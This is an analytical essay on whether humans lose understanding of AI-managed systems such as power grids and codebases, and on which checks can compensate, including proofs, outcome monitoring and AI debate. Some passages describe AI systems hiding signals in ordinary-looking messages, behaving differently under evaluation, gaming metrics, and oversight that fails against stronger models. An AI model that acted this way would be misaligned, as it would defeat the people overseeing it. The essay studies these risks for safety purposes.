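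According to the SUFE article, the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them is widening. This is plausible, but nobody can be sure without a common measure. AI could also speed up interpretability research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. But interpretability is only one kind of safety work, so it gets less than these figures suggest.

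### AI that helps to build the next AI

Horvitz and West warn that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding". There is good evidence that AI does much of this work. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did at least large parts of the work on more than 90% of the research, but Anthropic says it was not fully autonomous in any part the company measured.

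OpenAI has reported a similar change. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises a November letter to the British prime minister from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. By OpenAI's account, each of its researchers directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents complete almost half of the research tasks that last several hours. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

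These figures measure who does the work, not how much people understand. But AISI's letter gives a reason to expect understanding to decline. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warns that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. Errors that those systems miss could then affect later models.

In the grid example, an AI agent preparing training data for the next model might throw out records of extreme heat because they look like instrument errors. The next model would be slightly worse at handling heatwaves. If it then helped write the safety tests for its successor, it might leave heatwaves out of those too. An engineer investigating a blackout two models later would have to reconstruct decisions made by models the company no longer uses.

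A complete log of an AI agent's actions would give an investigator more to work with than a human researcher's notes and memory. But nobody could read all of a large log, so the investigator would probably need AI to search it. Anthropic, which screens every action its agents propose, screened more than a billion in August and blocked about one in 47,000.

People also don't have to start again with every model, because some of what they learn about one applies to the next. But they may have less time to learn it. ai-monitor reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast because of AI's help. AISI thinks AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but remains "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls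 for global action*. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures in the letter are the companies' own estimates.

Horvitz and West are right that AI is helping to build AI and that its share of the work has grown quickly. It is harder to say whether people already understand the resulting models less well than they understood earlier ones, because the companies' figures do not measure this.

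### Agents that interact

People who understand each AI agent may still be unable to predict what a group of them will do. Suppose one AI runs the grid while thousands of others, owned by different companies, charge home batteries when electricity is cheap. Each battery agent follows a simple strategy, but if they all react to the same fall in price, they could overload a power line that none of their owners was watching.

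The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 agents can form 4,950. Most pairs may never interact, but testers do not always know in advance which ones will.

Reid and colleagues argue that controlling agents gets harder as more organisations become involved. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect or stop any of them. If several companies use a shared platform, each can control only its own agents and has to rely on agreed rules for the rest. The open internet has no central authority. A failure can then come from an interaction that no single organisation can correct.

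Horvitz and West expect another difficulty, "interactional opacity", in which agents may gradually develop ways of communicating that work well for them but that people cannot follow. They want researchers to study groups of agents and encourage forms of communication people can understand. Plain language would help but would not guarantee understanding, because agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking messages. Reid and colleagues include both hidden signals and communication people cannot read among the failures organisations should prepare for. Evidence that either has made an important real-world system harder to run is much more limited than the evidence that AI helps to build AI.

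AISI has also looked more broadly at whether people can catch agents that misbehave. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### Code that nobody reads

The best figures on unread work come from software, because programmers keep a record of every change. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code at Anthropic. A member of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that an internal agent called Claude Tag landed 65% of the product engineering team's changes.

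Wang (2026), in Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In Anthropic's separate main codebase, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes a day for one minute each would take 500 hours, which is full-time work for about 63 people. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 600 people.

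The Claude Code team aims for most changes to go through with at most one person involved, who can be the author. AI agents look for bugs in each change, and other agents vote on whether each suspected bug is real. An automatic classifier then rates the change's risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

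Even an approved change may get little attention. O'Reilly describes a process in which reviewers skim most changes for obvious problems and poor design, and assume that other checks have established that the code works. This is partly a response to reviewer overload. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code output per engineer had risen 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's customers said that many changes were being skimmed rather than read closely. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* mentions a finding that half of developers don't check AI-generated code, because checking it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code.

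The Claude Code team's results look good so far. Between June and September, the number of changes it accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. But the total number of mistakes may not have fallen. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes than before. These figures also leave out mistakes that no person or automatic check has noticed.

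Wang says the purpose of code review is both to catch faults and to help the team understand its own code. The share of changes the team later undoes is a reasonable measure of how well it catches faults, but a very poor measure of how well it understands the code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. That may not be a problem if different people understand different parts, as with a national grid. But there might be important parts of the code that nobody understands, and a team could have that problem for a long time without undoing a larger share of its changes.

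Companies outside the AI industry have had mixed results. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's engineers roughly doubled the number of changes they made on their busiest weekdays. By June 2026, AI was writing at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents rose roughly in proportion to changes, which suggests that each change was about as risky as before.

At Trellis (2026), output rose 55% after programmers began using AI heavily, while review comments rose only 19%. Reviewers requested about as many corrections per change as before. Trellis concludes that the review burden per unit of code has fallen. The code may be better, or reviewers may be reading it less carefully, and the number of comments is not enough to tell which.

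Reading every line may not be the right standard. Willison (2026) argues that it was never the most effective way to validate a change. Running the software often reveals more. AI reviewers also find faults that people would probably have missed. O'Reilly describes an agent that found an unrelated bug in nearby code while reviewing a change to a storage system's encryption. A company could use AI this way to clean up old software and make it easier to understand.

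AI reviewers that run on the same model may miss the same faults. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's own work, a second AI model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already approved and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One programmer's logs are not a representative sample, and paddo may have asked for a second review mainly on difficult changes. The results are still a good reason not to treat approvals from several copies of one model as independent opinions.

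### Requiring explanations that people can test

Horvitz and West propose that AI systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations for people to examine. To be useful, these explanations must make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, not just sound convincing. Suppose the grid's AI attributes a lower threshold on one line to hot weather. An engineer can give it the same network on a cool day. If it still proposes the lower threshold, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

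Each test takes staff time and computing power. Testing the explanation for every change would soon overload the operator's engineers again, so the operator would probably have to test every change to critical equipment and a random sample of the rest. Developers could also accidentally make explanations less reliable if they train the AI on what reviewers approve, as with agents' summaries. Horvitz and West are also concerned that models may learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them and give the answers the evaluator expects.

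There is also a case against requiring explanations at all. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of "epistemic opacity", which roughly means that a process is opaque to people who do not know all the steps that matter for judging its result. Physicists learned a great deal from some computer simulations that were opaque in this sense. A strict rule requiring explanations might have deprived them of those simulations, and might deprive biologists of AlphaFold today.

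Physicists, however, could compare many of their simulations with theory or experiment. An explanation adds less safety when people have a good independent test, as they do for a machine-checked proof. Requiring an explanation makes more sense when no such test exists and a mistake would be hard to reverse.

Someone also has to judge disputed explanations. A later essay on Crooked Timber notes that modern states give courts and science special authority over questions of fact, and that both are relatively slow and costly. If a grid regulator examined explanations as thoroughly as a court does, it would have to limit how many changes the operator could make.

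### Choosing simpler designs

An operator could instead build a system that needs less explaining. The operator might let AI adjust protection settings only within fixed limits, use five agents instead of fifty, or allow major changes only twice a year. In the earlier formula, a simpler system increases the share that engineers can learn each month, and fewer changes reduce how much of their knowledge goes out of date. Bainbridge recommended something similar for decisions that people have to check.

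A team can also give an AI rules that people can read, even when they can't understand the AI itself. Anthropic's Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, fix and approve code, follows an approval policy that the customer writes in a file. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), the policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve others. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in a mode where Claude only observes. Everyone on the team can read the policy, but they can't learn from it whether Claude has judged a particular change correctly.

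Simpler systems usually perform somewhat worse. A simple rule for choosing which power stations to run might burn more fuel every day and cause more small failures than a complicated one. The operator would be accepting definite losses to reduce the chance of a rare disaster that it may never face, which would be especially hard for a company with competitors to justify.

Simple parts can also behave in complicated ways together, as the battery agents do, and a design can be too simple for its job. If the fixed limits on protection settings are wrong for a new kind of weather, staff may start making exceptions, which could become harder to follow than the AI would have been. Simpler designs therefore seem most attractive where they reduce performance only a little, or where people would have to take over quickly in a crisis.

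### Allowing more time between models

If developers waited longer before using each new model to help build the next, people would have more time to study it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used this way. The wait applies to AI development, so it would not necessarily stop customers from using the model in the meantime.

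The delay would still have serious drawbacks. If a company produced a much stronger model every 180 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. But people might have to wait longer for new medicines or better defences against cyberattacks, and a company that waited could lose its lead to one that did not.

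Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, present a case for slowing AI development now, until developers and governments have the security and risk management to stop later if necessary. Christiano worries mainly about AI seizing power rather than people forgetting how their systems work, but extra time could help with both.

Opponents doubt that governments should impose a delay. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace development safely on their own. According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump has made winning the AI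 race against China a top priority, and a delay that applied only to American companies would make that harder.

A fixed wait might also achieve less than intended. A company could avoid it by making several modest improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". The 90 days are also useful only if people spend them studying the model, and a company that kept nearly all its researchers and computers working on capabilities would understand the model little better at the end.

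Regulators would also need a way to confirm that a company was not using the new model in its own research during the wait. Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. Evaluators with that much access could probably tell whether the company was following the rule, but other developers would have to grant similar access.

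## Whether people can check what they do not understand

The most serious objection to the argument is that people may not need to understand the systems that AI runs. Few passengers on a jet could explain how its engines work, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. The argument's fourth premise is that checks which do not require understanding will not make up for the loss of understanding. That premise looks weak if people already rely safely on so much that they do not understand.

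### When it makes sense to trust an expert

Philosophers have long asked when a layperson should accept an expert's judgement without being able to assess the reasons for it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies their answers to AI. A doctor is an "epistemic authority" for a patient if the doctor is much better placed to find out what is wrong and is able and willing to help, and if the patient recognises this. Lange thinks some AI systems may already qualify in narrow fields, because reliability matters more than whether the system has beliefs.

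Some philosophers hold that people should let an authority's judgement replace their own reasons entirely, citing the authority's track record. Suppose an AI correctly judges whether a protection setting is safe 99% of the time and an engineer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 20.6% of settings, and the AI will be right in 96% of those disagreements. An engineer who overruled the AI in every disagreement would reduce accuracy from 99% to 80%.

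Lange thinks complete deference goes too far. Users may wrongly assume that a very accurate AI has already considered everything they know. The AI may also not show the signs of failure that a human expert would, such as hesitation or incoherent reasoning. Current language models can express doubt and write out their reasoning, so this second problem applies less to them than to a system that returns only a number. But Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, notes that people tend to take fluency, or the mere presence of an explanation, as a sign of competence, so a clear explanation can make an error more persuasive.

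Lange argues that people should defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, but reconsider when the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or when they know something the system probably did not consider. An engineer who merely disagreed with a setting would still defer, unless she knew, for example, that a storm had damaged the line last week.

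People need some knowledge to apply these tests. A manager can't tell that a heatwave falls outside the validated range without knowing the range. But the manager doesn't have to work it out, because a regulator could publish the range and a thermometer could trigger a warning when the temperature goes outside it. Deference can therefore be safe for people who know very little, as long as somebody else knows enough to say when it should stop.

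### What makes ordinary reliance safe

Passenger jets are safe partly because engineers understand them well enough to predict their behaviour and repair their faults. It also helps that crashes are very hard to miss, that regulators and airlines check the manufacturer's work, and that an airline that loses confidence in one aircraft can fly another.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when one of these supports weakens. Two of the jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, so the check on Boeing was less independent than passengers might have assumed. The other supports limited the damage. Nobody could overlook the crashes, engineers worked out the cause, and airlines used other aircraft while the regulator kept the MAX grounded for about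 20 months.

Aspirin is harder to reconcile with the view that somebody must always understand, because doctors prescribed it without knowing how it worked. But they lacked only that explanation. They could predict the drug's effects, recognise when it was doing harm and give the patient something else. Those abilities cover most of what the grid's managers need.

Calculators are another common comparison. Osano argues that they did little harm partly because students had usually learned the basics first, and partly because calculators are reliable at the few things they do. Osano thinks this history can't show that relying on generative AI is safe, because it does not reliably indicate when a task is beyond its abilities.

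AI management does not necessarily remove any of the conditions that make flying safe, but it could weaken all of them at once. Passengers can safely fly without understanding jet engines only because engineers understand them, whereas in the grid example, the engineers who understood the protection settings have retired. A slow loss of safety margin would also be harder to notice than a blackout. If the operator uses one company's model to propose settings, review them and investigate incidents, it has no independent check. It may also have no alternative to the model, because nobody can run the grid by hand.

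People in that position could still demand proof that each setting is safe, watch how well the grid performs, or ask another AI to check the work.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku. A certificate is evidence that lets a simple program confirm an answer, however it was found. In mathematics, a certificate is usually a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. People who rely on the proof have to trust the checking program, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

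Checking a proof by computer can be safer than relying on expert judgement. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how a journal's referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the most efficient way to pack spheres. They could not certify the proof as a whole, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that three have since been withdrawn, all from the group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if formal proofs prevent mistakes, though withdrawals count only the mistakes that somebody has noticed.

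The Jacobian conjecture is an unusually clear example of checking without understanding. It concerns polynomial functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture said that if such a function can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. In July 2026, mathematicians using the AI model Claude Fable found a counterexample with three inputs and three outputs.

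Checking it takes two short calculations. The first is of a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which equals −2 at every point. This guarantees that the function can be undone near each point. The second is of the function's output for the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which is (−1/4, 0, 0) in all three cases. Someone who knows only the output cannot tell which input produced it, so the function cannot be undone everywhere.

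These calculations do not explain why such a function exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao compares the roughly 1,300 equations that had to hold with the 120 adjustable numbers in a general polynomial of the same degree. With so many more equations than adjustable numbers, the existence of a counterexample seems extremely unlikely.

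Tao then gives an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic produces a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear expression, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, so three inputs can share an output. The rest of the construction makes the function reversible near every point and fits it into three dimensions. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why the last step works.

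People could know that the conjecture was false before they had the explanation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also checks the example in Isabelle/HOL, a different system from Lean. A bug in one checker would be unlikely to affect both.

### What a certificate certifies

The claim about the Jacobian counterexample is short, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before AI was involved. Other claims are harder to state correctly. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in many of their results. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which a computer must determine whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis was that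 even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with n.

Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

exp(n ÷ √log n)

As n grows, n ÷ √log n becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so the time grows more slowly than would be possible if the hypothesis were true. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called OpenAI's announcement the week's big news in *Computational Complexity*.

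The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a Lean proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but someone who needed the paper's exact bound could not rely on the Lean proof to verify it.

Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports the computer scientist Stefan Szeider's general point that people still had to check that the statement proved in Lean meant the same as the paper's claim. Making this check can take real expertise. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow complains that computational complexity is very messy to state formally.

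A certificate may also fail to match the explanation that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the solution's Lean proof does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even if the Lean code is correct, a mathematician who studied the paper to learn how the certified proof works might be studying the wrong argument.

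De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. Logical proofs used to be intelligible to at least their writers, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen discusses an AI proof that extended Yuen's own earlier theorem. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, partly because there was reportedly a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it.

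In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that understanding gives mathematics its value, but points out that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages. Mathematicians might likewise come to understand an AI's proof collectively.

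The loss of understanding matters even to people who only want answers. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that people who are missing crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. They may ask a question, get a correct answer, and never realise that a different question would have been more useful.

For the grid, that could be dangerous. A certificate for a protection setting would have the form

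If A is true, the setting satisfies S

where A is a set of assumptions about the network and S is the specification, meaning the property that the setting must have. S might be that the equipment disconnects any faulty line within a tenth of a second and leaves healthy lines alone. A would include how much current each line can carry. The proof could be perfect and the setting could still black out a city, because extreme heat had reduced a line's capacity below the figure in A, or because S considered only one fault at a time and the heatwave caused two.

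People can write a specification without knowing how to design a setting that meets it, and they can reuse it for thousands of settings. The engineers who understand the grid could write it before they retire, so certificates are one of the best answers to the fourth premise. But Catalini and colleagues treat keeping AI in line with people's intentions as continuing maintenance rather than something to specify once. New batteries, new weather and new kinds of power station would require changes to A or S, so the grid would still need some people who knew enough to make those changes.

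### Watching the results

People can also judge a system by what happens when they use it, which is how doctors learned to trust aspirin. This works well when failures are frequent, quick and visible. If a grid's AI schedules too little power, the supply frequency falls within seconds, and a cheap meter can detect the drop even if nobody knows how the AI made its schedule.

A rare failure is much harder to rule out this way. If the chance of a catastrophic blackout is p each year, and the years are independent, then

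Chance of n years without one = (1 − p)^n

A grid with a 5% annual chance of catastrophe would have about a 36% chance of getting through 20 years without one. Its managers could easily mistake those 20 years for proof that the grid was safe. To be 95% confident that the annual chance was below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Airlines make millions of flights a year, so they don't have to wait as long. A hundred similar grids could also collect 3,000 years of experience in 30 years, but only if they failed independently. If they all used the same AI, a flaw that appeared in extreme heat might affect many of them in the same summer, and their cooler years would have provided little evidence about it.

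Harm can also appear long after its cause. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and seemed safe to the adults who took it. By the time doctors established in 1961 that it was causing severe birth defects, it had harmed thousands of babies. If an AI postponed maintenance on a power grid, the harm could be similarly delayed, since transformers may run without trouble for years before they start to fail.

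Managers might even count the postponed maintenance as an improvement if they judge the AI by how many minutes of electricity supply each customer loses in a year. Maintenance sometimes requires planned outages, so the AI can improve its score by doing less of it. Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that satisfies what an organisation measures but violates what it wanted. This can happen without anyone cheating, if the AI is very good at achieving the target it was given.

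Tests of AI have had related problems. Margondai and colleagues describe research on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that developers use to compare models. Leaked solutions and weak tests may have inflated the reported success rates severalfold. A company that chose a model based on those scores could be disappointed even though every score was recorded accurately.

The grid's managers could watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as overheating transformers, low spare capacity and near misses. They could also simulate extreme weather instead of waiting for it. Both would help a great deal, but someone has to know which signs and which kinds of weather matter. With outcome monitoring, as with certificates, people don't have to understand everything, but they still have to understand what could go wrong.

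### AI that checks AI

If people no longer know what could go wrong, they might ask an AI to tell them. Scalable oversight is research on methods, often involving AI assistance, that let people judge work they could not judge alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of the best-known methods, debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not find a mistake alone will recognise it once the opposing debater points it out.

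Early experiments were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could use without trusting either side.

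Those judges lacked information, whereas the grid's managers can see all the data but lack the skill to interpret it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested both situations, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate worked better than having the judge answer directly when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

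In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger system were 400 Elo points ahead. A chess player with that lead would expect to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

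| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

These estimates are discouraging, and they fall further as the gap widens. But the stronger system in each game is trying to win, while the argument about lost understanding does not depend on the AI being hostile. An unintended error should be easier to find than one a capable opponent has hidden.

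Debate also has a problem with long arguments, in which a debater can hide a flaw so well that the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules to prevent this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They prove that under these rules an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the argument does not depend on tiny changes in the probability of individual steps. It is unclear how many real engineering arguments meet that condition.

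For honest mistakes, the more important question is whether the AI that makes a mistake and the AI that checks for it have the same blind spots. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, three checkers together miss only 0.1%. But suppose that 5% of all faults are of a kind that none of them can recognise. The share that gets past them is

Share missed = b + (1 − b) × m^k

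where b is the shared blind spot, m is each checker's chance of missing any other fault, and k is the number of checkers. With b at 5%, m has to be about 5.3% for each checker to miss 10% overall. Three checkers then miss just over 5%, about 50 times as many as if their errors were unrelated. Adding another hundred would barely help.

The problem is probably worse when the maker and the checker are the same model. A model will often avoid or correct faults it can recognise, so the faults that reach the checker are more likely to be ones it can't recognise.

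There is good evidence that models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Using one company's model to check another's may therefore help less than it seems to, and the benefit may shrink as models improve.

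Review by a second model can still help, as it did in the programmer paddo's logs, where it caught serious bugs that Claude had missed. Claude might have caught some of them on a second review, so a fair test would compare a second model's review with a second review by Claude.

Shared errors are easy to overlook because approval from several systems looks like independent agreement. An organisation could measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many get past all its checkers. If three checkers each miss 10% of the faults, and 5% get past all three, their errors overlap heavily. The test covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, so it would work best if people with experience outside the AI system, including retired engineers and accident investigators, chose the faults.

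An AI checker is much easier to trust when it produces something that people or simple programs can confirm. Engineers can test its claim that a setting will fail on a hot day by simulating that day. To support a claim that the setting is safe, the AI could supply a formal proof. A sound proof-checking program will reject an invalid proof even if the AI checker shares a blind spot with the AI that chose the setting, but both AIs might still have accepted the wrong specification.

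### Which systems each check can cover

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements. They assume that people can still write specifications and choose what to measure.

| System | Checkable proof | Watching results | AI checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | Strong, if people confirm what the formal statement means | Little use | Useful for explaining the proof |
| Balancing a grid from minute to minute | Useful for enforcing fixed limits | Strong, because errors appear in seconds | Useful as a backup |
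| Protection settings for a rare heatwave | Strong, if the assumptions include the heat | Weak, because failures are so rare | Useful, but may overlook the same conditions as the maker |
| Large codebase | Strong for small, critical parts | Good for crashes, weak for hidden security flaws | Good at finding bugs, but with shared errors |
| Medical diagnosis | Weak, because nobody can fully specify a correct diagnosis | Good for common diseases with prompt follow-up | Useful as a second opinion |
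| Long-term investment | Weak, because it depends on an uncertain future | Weak until the losses appear | Hard to test, because nobody yet knows the right answers |

The objection that people can safely rely on what they do not understand holds for much of what AI might manage. A grid operator could let AI balance the grid without understanding much about how it does so, as long as a meter and an independent cut-off were in place. The operator could also combine checks, such as requiring proofs for protection settings and having two different AI models search for missing assumptions.

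The fourth premise is most plausible for systems whose failures are rare or slow and whose goals are hard to specify. It could apply to a grid's heatwave setting if the last person who knew that heat reduces a line's capacity retired before anyone added that fact to the proof's assumptions. The proof would still pass, the grid's record would still look excellent, and an AI checker trained on that record might not detect the problem.

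## How lost understanding could lead to a catastrophe

If the bad heatwave setting gets past the proof, the managers and the AI checker, the country will have a blackout, but that may not be a catastrophe. People often lose skills with little harm. Hardly anyone can shoe a horse any more, and the United States lost a year and $69 million when it struggled to make Fogbank again.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a much higher threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. A lost skill could do that much harm only if a fault spread widely, people noticed it late and had no working fallback, and the damage outlasted the repair. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an older classification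 of global catastrophes with similar parts: a critical system, a way for harm to spread, and a failure to prevent or limit it.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways a failure can spread. Several systems may fail together because they share a weakness, or one failure may cause the next, as when a blackout cuts off the phones that repair crews need.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an example of a shared weakness. One faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows devices (McManus, 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites an estimate that the 500 largest US companies lost $5.4 billion directly. The outage was worldwide and expensive, but it was not a catastrophe, because the crashes were obvious and technicians knew how to remove the update.

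### When a blackout becomes a catastrophe

For the grid, a rough test is whether

Time to find the fault + time to restore manual operation > time until serious harm

In the table's scenario, a heatwave has blacked out a whole continent because every operator used the same AI. Serious harm begins when hospitals run out of generator fuel and cities run out of clean water. All the numbers in the table are invented.

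| Situation | Days to find the fault | Days to restore manual operation | Days until serious harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers are in practice | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 days to spare |
| The fault is harder to find | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 day to spare |
| There are too few engineers | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 day to spare |
| Both problems | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 days late |
| Nobody can run the grid by hand | 4 | 60 | 7 | 57 days late |
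| Nobody can, but a backup controller works | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 days to spare |

The fault could take four days to find because the bad setting looks like all the others. Engineers who restart the grid without correcting that setting will see the same lines disconnect again. Restoring manual operation could take five days if there are too few engineers and the neighbouring operators, who have the same problem, can't lend any. The continent can cope with either delay but not with both. If both happen, the power would come back two days after serious harm begins, so the disaster would be terrible but fairly short.

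The outage becomes a catastrophe because restoring power takes 60 days instead of five. An operator whose staff have never run the grid by hand may need that long to find retired engineers and train people. It would be hard to keep people alive on a continent without electricity for two months.

In the last row, the staff know just as little, but an independent controller restores the supply in a day. Lost understanding is therefore much less dangerous when the operator has a fallback that doesn't depend on that understanding. The simplest fallback would be to return to last year's settings, which might take an hour, but those settings may no longer fit the network if the AI has been redesigning it every few weeks.

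The test also assumes that people must find the fault before they start restoring the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people don't need a complete explanation before they intervene. If engineers could replace all the AI's settings at once without finding the bad one, they could do both jobs at the same time. With both problems, they would need five days instead of nine and would have two days to spare.

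A very reliable AI could also shorten the time between a failure and serious harm. After 20 years without a major blackout, hospitals and water companies might cut their emergency supplies from seven days to two. Practised engineers who need three days to find the fault and restore the grid would then finish a day after supplies ran out, even if their skills had not declined.

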